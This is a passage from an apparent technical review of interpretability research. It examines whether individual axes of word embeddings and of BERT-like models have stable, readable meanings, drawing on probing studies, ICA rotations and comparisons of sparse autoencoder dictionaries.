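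McCann's main evidence that R is random is its distance from the identity matrix, which leaves every axis in place. This distance doesn't test whether the same axes recur in a second model. It averaged 31.99, and a random rotation of 512 axes would give √(2 × 512) = 32.00. If the second model had the same axes in a different order, R would be a permutation, a matrix that only renumbers them. A random permutation leaves about one axis in place, so its distance from the identity would be about √(2 × 511), or 31.97. The eigenvalues of R, which McCann also compared with those of random rotations, would look similar for a permutation too.

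The distance from R to the nearest permutation is more informative. It was 29.6, and it would be 0 if all the axes recurred. McCann attributes the small drop from 32.0 to chance, since the search picks the best of an enormous number of permutations. So it is unlikely that a large share of the axes recur intact, though the test would miss axes that recur with their signs reversed.

Experiments on averaging models also suggest that renumbering isn't enough to align separately trained transformers. Averaging the weights of two such models usually gives a poor model, and Theus and colleagues found that renumbering alone (permutation) often failed to fix this. When they also allowed a single rotation of the whole residual stream, they could average separately trained GPT-2 models with little loss. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026)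 extended this kind of alignment to language models with up to about a billion parameters.

These results are compatible with those of de Varda and colleagues because the preference for native axes is weak. A distance of 29.6 means that even the best-matched axes overlap by only 0.14 on average, where 1 is identical, and most or all of that is chance. For retrained Pythia models, the gap between native and random axes was 0.009 to 0.017. An effect of that size would hardly be visible in R, but averaging over hundreds of axes and comparing many models can detect it. Retrained models thus differ mostly by an arbitrary rotation, though they tend slightly to put similar information on single axes.

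The arbitrary part matters more to a researcher who finds that axis 212 of one model tracks plurals, because a retrained copy probably has no single axis that tracks them. Even the best-matched axes in the two Pythia-160M models had an average correlation of 0.30, and most of that correlation remained after a random rotation. The direction for plurals is more likely to carry over to the copy, provided the researcher first estimates R.

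### What this predicts for BERT and word2vec

De Varda and colleagues did not test BERT or static embeddings. BERT's gains, which act on the stream itself, and its training with Adam are both reasons to expect privileged axes. BERT's gap could therefore be larger than those of the 12 models, but how much the gains contribute is an open question.

Predictions based on the optimizer are clearer for static embeddings. Two word2vec tables trained from different seeds should match about equally well before and after a random rotation, while two GloVe tables, which are trained with AdaGrad, should match better before the rotation. Zobnin's comparison of fastText tables came close to this test but didn't include random rotations. The full test would only require training two tables of each kind and computing the same score with words instead of sentences.

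## What do single BERT axes tell a researcher who reads or probes them?

To find out what one of BERT's axes responds to, a researcher can sort a large collection of text by its values on that axis and read the top examples. Researchers can also train a probe to predict a property such as tense from the axis, alone or with a few others. Either method can produce a convincing interpretation of an axis that has no particular meaning.

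### Reading the top of an axis

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the last-layer vector of a special token that BERT adds to the start of every text. They picked axes at random and, for each, read the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest values on that axis.

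On axis 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of a particular song, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences opened with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Someone who had seen only one of these lists could have confidently named the axis, but the name would have depended on the corpus.

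To measure how common this is, the researchers mixed lists from native axes with lists from random directions and lists of random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each list without knowing where it came from.

| Origin of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native axis | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
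| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per axis. (The counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, so this average probably rests on fewer than 25 axes.)

The odd-word-out tests of GloVe and word2vec had no baseline of random directions. In BERT, the top sentences for random directions were just as readable as those for native axes, so readable top sentences are no evidence that an axis is special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. Judging by the counts, the true difference between axes and random directions could be about 20 points either way, so the result is compatible with the small advantage of native axes that de Varda and colleagues measured in other models.

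Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and a linear classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along an axis therefore come from a different region for each corpus. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten are often similar, whichever way the axis points. The annotators also contributed, since one found 1.6 patterns per list and another fewer than 0.6.

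Unusual sentences made the top-ten lists for different axes look more alike. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 axes. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10%.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept global if sentences about it become steadily more common along some direction, from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region of one corpus. A local concept has no such direction because its sentences only form a cluster. Only a global concept satisfies claim 4, that a direction indicates the same property in every context, but sentences from a local cluster can score highest on an axis just as easily as sentences about a global concept.

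To look for global concepts, the researchers sorted each corpus's sentences into fifths by their value on an axis and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each fifth. A word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five groups 1.7% of the time by chance. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30% of axis-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in four unrelated corpora, so some global directions exist, but most of the trends were specific to a dataset.

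Even a trend that appears in all four corpora doesn't give an axis a readable meaning. The frequency of *can* changed steadily along 120 of the 768 axes, and the frequency of *not* along 77. A single direction for *can* that isn't aligned with any one axis would be enough to produce the trends for *can*, since it would have a component on many axes.

All these results concern sentence vectors, which are taken from a token that doesn't stand for any word. That token is also the first in its text, and first tokens often have extreme values on some axes. So the vector of a single word, such as *bank*, may behave differently on axis 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too, but they leave the vectors of individual words to future work.

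### How many axes does a property take?

Probing relies less on the annotator's imagination, because the researcher chooses the property in advance. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell made the most direct comparison of static and contextual axes in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020). They probed fastText vectors and the last layer of a multilingual BERT for grammatical properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages.

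Trying every set of axes is impossible. Even building up a set of 50 one axis at a time would require training about 38,000 ordinary probes for each property. The researchers therefore designed a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of the property, such as past tense, it fits a multivariate bell curve (a Gaussian) to the vectors of words with that value. The curve has an average vector μ_v and a matrix Σ_v, which records how much each axis varies and how the axes vary together. For any set C of axes, the probability of v given a word's values h_C on those axes is

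p(v | h_C) ∝ p(v) · N(h_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C),

where p(v) is how common the value is and N is the height of the bell curve at h_C. To obtain the curve for C, the program simply deletes the entries for all other axes from μ_v and Σ_v.

Suppose past-tense verbs average 2 on an axis and present-tense verbs average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenses are equally common. A verb with the value 1.5 is then in the past tense with probability 0.73. The program finds the best single axis in this way, then the axis that adds most to it, and so on up to 50 axes. It chooses the axes on one part of the data and tests them on another.

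The score is the share of the uncertainty about a property that the chosen axes remove. With two axes, fastText scored 0.306 on average, about twice as much as BERT. With 50 axes, the gap shrank to 0.053. A property took roughly 10 axes in fastText and about 35 in BERT. In the Indic languages, though, BERT was already ahead with two axes. With 50 axes, BERT was also ahead for animacy, gender and number.

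However, the published fastText vectors have 300 axes and BERT's have 768, so 10 fastText axes are 3.3% of the total and 35 BERT axes are 4.6%. If a property's direction were random in both models, the best two axes would hold about 6% of its squared length in fastText and about 3% in BERT. Vector size alone could therefore explain much of fastText's lead at two axes, though this comparison is rough because the score isn't proportional to squared length.

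The counts also depend on the choice of axes. If either model's vectors were rotated so that one axis lay along the direction for tense, that axis alone could capture most of the information about tense. FastText's axes are largely arbitrary, so its ten axes for tense are probably just the ten that happen to be closest to the relevant directions. A small count therefore suggests that the axes are meaningful only if randomly rotated vectors need more axes.

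FastText's letter sequences give it a further advantage for grammar, because regular English past forms all include the same vector for the ending *-ed*.

A set of axes can also be sufficient even if the model stores the same information elsewhere. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) drew random sets of axes from multilingual BERT and trained a separate linear probe on each. They tested six properties, each in a different language, and used the same score.

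| Randomly chosen axes | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 250 | 0.70 |
| 768 (all) | 0.81 |

Fifty axes chosen at random scored almost half as much as all 768, which means that many different sets of axes are usable. Stańczak and colleagues also found that the Gaussian probe breaks down on larger sets, because the values on many axes don't follow a bell curve. For random sets of 50 axes, its average score was −1.20, which is worse than ignoring the vectors and guessing from how common each grammatical value is. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues guarded against this by reporting the best score reached so far, but their scores may have levelled off at 35 axes partly because of the probe's limits.

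### What a probe can learn from the word alone

In most probing data, the same words occur in the training and test sentences, so a probe can do well by recognizing a word and recalling its label. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word type a random label, such as 10 for every occurrence of *run*. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing the words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. The results below are for parts of speech in ELMo.

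| Probe | Layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer | 2 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

The linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer are almost equally accurate on the real labels, at 97.2% and 97.3%, but the one with a hidden layer is far better at memorizing words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also casts doubt on layer 1's small lead over layer 2, which Hewitt and Liang suggest may arise because word identity is easier to read from layer 1.

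Researchers still use control tasks, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents as the baseline for probe accuracy. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than a simple baseline, while probes trained on the real labels reached 94 to 100%. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. Its method reached 74% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests had suggested that it learns little by itself.

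A more direct remedy is to keep test words out of the training data. For static vectors, this only requires splitting the vocabulary. It is harder for contextual vectors because they require whole sentences, and any two large sets of sentences share frequent words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) instead divides the training sentences into halves, trains the probe on one half, and compares its accuracy on test words found only in that half (seen) with its accuracy on test words found only in the other half (unseen). The results below are for a linear probe that predicted Czech parts of speech from a translation model's static input vectors and contextual output vectors.

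| Training sentences | Static, seen | Static, unseen | Contextual, seen | Contextual, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5% | 74.3% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.0% | 82.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 95.8% | 95.9% |

With 50 training sentences, the static vectors score 8 points higher than the contextual ones on seen words and 13 points lower on unseen words. Static vectors are easy to memorize because a seen word has the same vector in training and testing. The method mainly measures rarer words, since common ones occur in both halves.

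Memorization may have favoured fastText in the comparison with BERT, because Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the standard split of their corpora, in which training and test sentences share many words. However, a probe on two axes can memorize much less than one on hundreds. Repeating the comparison on words absent from the probe's training data would show how much of fastText's lead remains.

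A static baseline can correct for what the word itself predicts. The usual correction subtracts the score of a probe on static vectors from the score of a probe on contextual vectors. This can mislead. An axis that marked only unusual uses, such as a noun used as a verb, would score below the baseline although it carried exactly the information that the static vector lacks. Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of that name, gives the probe both vectors and computes

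score(static and contextual) − score(static alone).

Under the usual correction to probing results, part-of-speech information appears to fade in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing shows that the information that fades was already available in the input vector, and that the part-of-speech information added by context persists into much deeper layers.

### Information that the model doesn't use

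Some researchers rank axes by the size of their weights in a linear probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warn that correlated axes make such rankings unreliable. If two axes always have the same value, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) give identical predictions, so the size of the weights doesn't show which axis matters more.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested three ways of ranking multilingual BERT's axes. One used a linear probe's weights, another used the Gaussian probe's choices, and the third used no probe, ranking axes by how far their averages differ between, say, past and present verbs. They tried each ranking with both probes in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of these, one probe with a random or reversed ranking could beat the other probe with a good ranking. High accuracy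 on the top axes can therefore come from a good probe instead of a good choice of axes.

They also changed the axes inside the model to test whether it uses them. Setting axes to zero had little effect. In most cases, the model's predictions stayed the same with about 400 of the 768 axes set to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. Shifting the axes from one class's average toward the other's changed far more predictions. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 axes made 49% of the predictions wrong, and in 37% of all predictions the new word was the original one in a different gender. Setting 50 axes from the same ranking to zero made 1% wrong and never produced the original word in a different gender.

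Zeroing those axes failed, but that doesn't prove the model ignores them, because other axes with the same information may compensate. *Refit the Probe* makes a similar point about directions in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Shifting can also succeed on axes the model doesn't normally depend on, since the largest shifts were eight times the difference between the two averages and may have moved values well outside the range of ordinary text.

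Ranking axes by averages usually gave the worst probe results but worked best for changing the model's output. The axes that best predict a property may therefore not be the ones that most influence the output.

Antverg and Belinkov found that 70 of the 100 top axes for grammatical number in Spanish were also among the top 100 in French, where chance would give 13. Stańczak and colleagues report a similar overlap among five languages. Because all the languages pass through the same model, a shared direction for number would cause this overlap even if the axes were arbitrary. The overlap is therefore evidence that the direction carries over between languages, but it doesn't show that individual axes have meanings of their own.

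### Neurons in newer models

Much of the recent work on single units studies neurons inside the feed-forward step, where the architecture makes individual axes special, rather than the axes of a token's vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 100 such neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They also found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder.

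Most neurons are still hard to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study that automatically generated descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. The descriptions predicted the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well, but failed for the vast majority. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet with directions from a sparse autoencoder and found that the neurons were less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. It also found that the autoencoder's directions didn't correlate strongly with any single axis of the residual stream.

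Newer methods therefore don't assume one meaning per neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) looks for several concepts per neuron and takes its examples from both chat logs and web pages, so its descriptions are less likely to fit only one corpus. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) looks for groups of neurons that respond together.

### Checking a claim about one axis

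Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, single out BERT's axis 544 for negation. They had a language model write 1,000 sentence pairs such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful", and averaged BERT's last-layer vectors over each sentence. They scored each axis by how well its values separate the two sentences of a pair. A classifier using only the top-scoring axes separated affirmative from negated sentences with 93% accuracy, compared with 50% on a control set of unrelated sentences.

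The control set makes a fault in the procedure unlikely, but it doesn't test whether axis 544 is special or whether it responds to negation as such. The following checks would:

1. Rotate all the vectors at random and repeat the whole search. Axis 544 is the best of 768, so its fair rival is the best of 768 random directions. A significant difference is not enough, because with 1,000 pairs even a tiny shift is significant, and many random directions would show one.
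2. Average the static input vectors of the same sentences and train the same classifier on them. The negated sentence in the example differs only by the word *not*, so a static table might do just as well. If it does, test whether axis 544 improves the prediction when the classifier also has the static vectors.
3. Define negation first, then change the material. The axis should respond to *never* and *nobody*, should not respond to *not only*, and should behave the same way in novels, news and questions. (Some probes for truth fail when researchers move them from single statements to conversations.)
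4. Standardize the values and look at the whole range. If the axis represents negation, the share of negated sentences should rise steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest, not just among the top ten.
5. Shift axis 544 by an amount that occurs in ordinary text, and see whether BERT's predictions change in ways that involve negation and little else. Shifts of the same size on other axes and along random directions provide the comparison.
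6. Look for a matching axis in a BERT model trained from another seed, allowing for a different number or sign. Without a match, the claim holds only for one set of trained weights.

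## Can rotated or learned axes restore readable meanings?

A claim about axis 544 of BERT uses the coordinates in which the model stores its vectors. Those coordinates are largely arbitrary, so a researcher can derive better ones from the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) does this by rotating whitened vectors, and a sparse autoencoder does it by learning a new, larger set of directions.

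### How ICA chooses its axes

ICA comes from signal processing, where it separates a recording of several people speaking at once into single voices. For word vectors, the voices are properties such as having to do with cars or being Italian, and each native axis records a mixture of them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average, so that every axis has a mean of 0.
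2. Whiten them. This means rotating them to their principal components, the directions of greatest spread, and dividing each new axis by its standard deviation. Every axis then has a variance of 1, and no two axes are correlated.
3. Rotate the whitened vectors until the values on each axis look as little like a bell curve as possible.

Whitening alone doesn't determine the axes, because if Z is the whitened table, with one row per word, then ZR is also whitened for every rotation R. The third step uses the central limit theorem to choose R. A sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so the values along an axis that mixes two properties look more like a bell curve than the values along an axis for either one.

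Suppose that 10 of 100 words relate to cars and 10 are Italian, and that only *ferrari* is both. A word gets the value 3 for each property it has and −0.33 for each it lacks.

| Words | Number | Cars | Italian | Axis 1 after a 45° rotation | Axis 2 after a 45° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ferrari* | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Other car words | 9 | 3 | −0.33 | 1.89 | −2.36 |
| Other Italian words | 9 | −0.33 | 3 | 1.89 | 2.36 |
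| All other words | 81 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.47 | 0 |

Both pairs of axes have variances of 1 and no correlation, so whitening can't distinguish them, but kurtosis can. Kurtosis is 8.1 on the axes for cars and Italian and 5.6 on the rotated axes, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

ICA determines the axes except for their order and signs, which claim 3 allows to vary. It also removes the stretching that word2vec's loss permits. Multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix changes the whitened vectors only by a rotation, which the third step undoes. The method fails if the data follow a bell curve in every direction, because ICA then has no basis for choosing one rotation over another.

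### Readable axes in static embeddings

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to skip-gram vectors with 300 axes. They scaled each word's vector to length 1 and named each axis after the word with the largest value on it. *Ferrari* has large values on two axes, which they write as ferrari = [cars] + [italian]. Likewise, *sushi* is [japanese] + [dishes] and *fellini* is [italian] + [film]. These equations are approximate, since the other 298 values aren't zero.

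One comparison of ICA with other rotations used an automatic version of the word intrusion test. The test divides the average distance between the intruder and an axis's top five words by the average distance among those five. A score of 1 means the intruder is, on average, no farther from the top words than they are from each other.

| Axes, all after whitening | Score |
|---|---|
| As close as possible to the native axes | 1.04 |
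| Principal components | 1.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

Varimax is an older rotation method that, on whitened data, is designed to give each word large values on only a few axes. Three related methods scored the same 1.26. These gains are consistent with Zobnin's result that rotation can't make axes more readable on average, because Zobnin's measure counts every pair of words. The measure used here counts only the words at the end of an axis, where a rotation can gather related words.

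People also find ICA axes easier to read. In the test by Musil and Mareček, annotators found the intruder in 42% of items for ICA, compared with 31% for raw word2vec axes. With the earlier correction for lucky guesses, 42% implies that about 27% of the ends are readable. Since an ICA axis usually has a meaning at only one of its two ends, slightly more than half of the axes have a readable end. The meanings can be oddly specific, and one axis groups the surnames of famous people called David. Meanings can also be combined by multiplying a word's values on two axes. For sound and animals, the words with the highest products include *growl*, *barking* and *purr*.

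ICA starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same vectors can give different axes. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran ICA ten times on fastText vectors with 300 axes and sorted the 3,000 axes it produced into 300 clusters. They scored each cluster by the average similarity of its members minus their average similarity to all other axes. Only 118 English, 104 Chinese and 64 Japanese clusters scored above 0.8. Stopping ICA too early may cause some of the instability, since the intrusion score that Yamagiwa and colleagues measured rose from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000. Checking that an axis reappears in a second run would help avoid naming an unstable one.

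The axes are not fully independent either, because real text doesn't exactly fit ICA's assumption that each vector is a weighted sum of independent components. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the remaining dependence in skip-gram vectors as the average of S_i² S_j², where S_i and S_j are a word's values on two axes. This average is 1 if the axes are independent. It was 1.93 for [dishes] and [beer], and 0.99 for [dishes] and an axis for philosophers and astronomers. It was 2.32 for an axis about DNA and one about acids, largely because words such as *ribose* have large values on both. An experiment that changes a vector's value on [dishes] but not on [beer] may therefore produce a combination of values that is rare in real text.

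### Matching BERT's axes with fastText's

The strongest evidence that contextual vectors have stable axes also comes from the 2023 paper. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran BERT-base on news sentences until they had vectors for 100,000 token occurrences. They applied ICA to these and, separately, to fastText vectors for 50,000 English words. They paired each fastText word with every occurrence of the same word in the BERT set. If a word occurred k times, they gave each of its pairs a weight of 1/k so that frequent words didn't dominate.

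They used these pairs to compute the correlation of each of fastText's 300 axes with each of BERT's 768. They then matched the two axes with the highest correlation, then the next two among those left, until every fastText axis had a partner. In a heat map of the 100 best matches, the paired ICA axes stand out, while most other combinations have correlations close to zero. The five best pairs concern first names, people and communities, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. Principal components matched less well, and their top words had no clear theme.

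This is good evidence that some directions in BERT carry the same meanings as directions in a static table. Neither model's axes influenced the other's, and a method that only found odd shapes in random noise would not be expected to find ships and the sea in both. But the procedure gives all 300 fastText axes a partner, even when the match is poor, so the number of pairs does not show how many axes match well. At least 468 of BERT's axes have no partner. The 100 axes in the heat map are 13% of BERT's total, and the researchers selected them for their high correlations.

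The correlations also limit how much a word's value can vary between sentences. If two matched axes have correlation r, word identity must account for at least r² of the variance on the BERT axis. A correlation of 0.5 would allow up to three quarters of the variance to come from differences between occurrences of the same word. Words that occur only once in the sample make the axes look more stable than they are, because a single occurrence can't show variation between sentences.

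### Several occurrences on one axis

For the heat map, Yamagiwa and colleagues chose the five fastText words with the highest values on each axis, then randomly chose three occurrences of each word in BERT. Choosing the top words makes the result look somewhat better, because those words fit the axis's name best. Words with moderate values could be much less consistent. But the random choice of occurrences is fair, and most of them had large values on the expected axis.

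The exceptions include *people* and *those*, whose values on the matching axis were less consistent, and *shore*, which had high values on [sea] in two sentences but almost zero in the third, where companies sold stock to "shore up their finances". For *shore*, as for *bank* in column D of the first section's table, claim 1 fails but claim 4 holds.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) returned to the three uses of *shore* in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*. The verb has large values on axes they call [control] and [causative verbs]. One of the nouns, from "Sydney's North Shore", also has a large value on [australia]. After whitening, the cosine similarity is 0.30 between the two nouns, and 0.05 and 0.13 between the verb and each noun. For unrelated vectors with 768 axes, it would typically differ from 0 by about 0.04. The two nouns are clearly related,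 but they differ on many axes even though they share a dictionary sense.

In the 2024 paper, Yamagiwa and colleagues also extended the matching to five models: GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. They report over 100 axes with a common meaning in all five, which is a third of GloVe's axes and about 13% of each other model's. This goes further than claim 3 requires, since the models differ in design and training data as well as random seed.

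The heat map for this comparison presents the results more favorably than the earlier one. The sample contained up to ten occurrences of each token, and for each displayed word, the researchers picked the occurrence with the largest value on the axis. If ten values follow a bell curve, the largest is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A word that fits the axis in only one sentence out of ten would look as though it always did, so the heat map can't show how stable a word's value is. This choice affects the correlations less than the heat map, because the matching used all the occurrences.

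Some axes in these models represent a single token more than a shared meaning. On one Pythia axis, nine of the ten highest occurrences are of *special*, and the tenth is of *extraordinary*. On another, nine are of the word piece *aud*. ICA searches for axes with a few extreme values, and ten similar vectors of one token can produce those values. Such an axis is very consistent across sentences, but a researcher can learn little from it beyond which token the model processed. Axis names can also describe the top occurrences poorly. On a BERT axis called [numbers], the top ten are of *the*, *of*, *were*, *also* and *been*.

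### Which axes register a change of meaning?

An axis for the sea is useful for *shore*, but it doesn't help detect that *plane* means an aircraft in one sentence and a flat surface in another. In *Investigating the Contextualised Word Embedding Dimensions*, Aida and Bollegala (2024) looked for axes that register a change of meaning for words in general. They used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, and XL-LEXEME, which is XLM-RoBERTa further trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

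For each pair of sentences, they measured the distance between the word's two vectors, using only the first 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the axes, and predicted a change of meaning if the distance was large. The first 10% of the principal components did as well as all the native axes in XL-LEXEME, and slightly worse in the original model, XLM-RoBERTa. ICA axes did worse than both in either model. In a second task, detecting words whose meaning had changed between two historical periods, the first 10% of XLM-RoBERTa's principal components beat all the native axes, and ICA again came last.

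This doesn't show that ICA axes lack the information. Principal components come in order of variance, while the researchers ordered the ICA axes by skewness, a measure of how one-sided their values are. An axis for cooking may be very one-sided and still carry no information about *plane*. ICA also gives every axis the same variance, so axes that mostly carry noise count as much in a distance as informative ones. Aida and Bollegala say they don't claim that principal components are superior. If each ICA axis represents one topic, different words should change on different axes, and no small fixed set of axes should capture the changes in all of them.

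Grouping related axes may help restore readable meanings. *SCDTour* (2025) puts ICA axes with similar meanings next to each other and merges neighbours. In one example, *attack* gained a medical sense through "heart attack". With 20 merged axes, SCDTour was the only method that consistently found axes for the new sense. With five, most methods found neither the new sense nor the old one.

If the categories are known beforehand, labelled text can be used to build an axis for each one. *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics* (Ficsor and Berend, 2021) converted BERT's 768 axes into 45, one for each broad category in the lexical database WordNet, such as animals or food. An original axis counts more toward a category the more its values differ in distribution between words inside and outside that category. Each word occurrence is then assigned to the category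 with the highest value. This was correct 65% of the time with BERT-base, and 70% when the vectors were first rewritten using a learned dictionary of 3,000 directions. An ordinary classifier using all 768 axes reached 74%. The 45 axes therefore keep much of the information about these categories, but they can't be used to discover categories that weren't on the original list.

### Dictionaries with more directions than axes

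ICA can't return more axes than the vectors have dimensions, but a model might represent many more properties than that, as long as only a few are present at a time. In two dimensions, for example, three properties that never occur together could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Giving each property its own coordinate would take all three directions, and ICA could return at most two.

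A sparse autoencoder learns such a list, called a dictionary. In the notation of Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, it rewrites a vector x as

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M,

where x₀ is a constant vector, the d_i are the learned directions, and the f_i say how strongly each is present. Researchers call the d_i, together with their strengths, features. None of the f_i is negative and most are zero. To compute them, the program multiplies x, after subtracting a constant, by a matrix, adds another constant to each result and sets negative numbers to zero. In the graph-paper example, each direction has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two, so a vector along one of them activates only that one. Training minimises

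|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i,

where x̂ is the reconstructed vector. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features, with λ setting the balance.

The directions are fixed after training, but their strengths change with each occurrence of a token. A good dictionary could have one feature for "space" as in astronomy and another for "space" as in a gap, and the token would activate whichever fits the sentence.

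### Do the features separate senses?

Minegishi and colleagues tested this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as *space* does in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, the meaning differs, as when one sentence is about astronauts in outer space. By default, their dictionaries had 32 times as many features as GPT-2's 768 axes. For each sentence, they recorded which feature the word activated most strongly. Ideally, that feature would differ between the two sentences exactly when the word's meaning does.

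Larger dictionaries generally did better, up to a certain size. Features also differed between senses more often in deeper layers, and more often in attention output than in feed-forward output or the residual stream. This agrees with Mickus and colleagues' finding that BERT's attention term reveals a word's sense about as well as the full vector does.

The results depend heavily on the measure. For layers and components, Minegishi and colleagues report specificity, the share of pairs with different meanings in which the strongest feature differs. But a dictionary whose strongest feature changed at random with every sentence would have a specificity of nearly 100%. Higher specificity in deeper layers could therefore mean that the features separate senses, or only that they depend more on the whole sentence. To tell which, one also needs to know how often the strongest feature stays the same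 when the meaning does.

Their ranking of dictionary types has the opposite weakness. The original design described above beat two newer ones, JumpReLU and TopK, on the F1 score, which combines the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same feature with the share of same-feature pairs that have the same meaning. A dictionary that ignored the sentence, as a static embedding does, would score 100% and 50% on these, for an F1 of 67%, so a high F1 doesn't by itself show that a dictionary separates senses. The ranking does support the more modest conclusion that reconstructing vectors more accurately for a given number of active features, as the newer designs do, doesn't guarantee that each feature has a single meaning.

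Looking only at the strongest feature may also miss distinctions between a word's senses. For example, the strongest feature might mark the token *space* in every sentence, while weaker features could still distinguish outer space from a gap.

### Dictionaries that differ between seeds

If a dictionary listed the features a model uses, training the dictionary again should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the output of one feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. Both used the same text in the same order, and only their random starting values differed.

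They matched the features one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners, once using the weights that detect each feature and once using the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

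Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per vector reduced it. Most of these results are for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active. The original sparse autoencoder design produced more similar dictionaries, and earlier studies found over 90% agreement for smaller dictionaries on GPT-2. The low figures therefore don't apply to every sparse autoencoder, but the drop in agreement as dictionaries grow is a problem for anyone who hopes that scale will produce a complete list of features.

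Paulo and Belrose automatically generated a description of each feature and tested how well it predicted where the feature was active. Descriptions of shared features were better on average, but some descriptions of unshared features also predicted activity very well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary had almost nothing in common with it. A feature can therefore satisfy claim 2 and still fail to reappear when someone retrains the dictionary on the same model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

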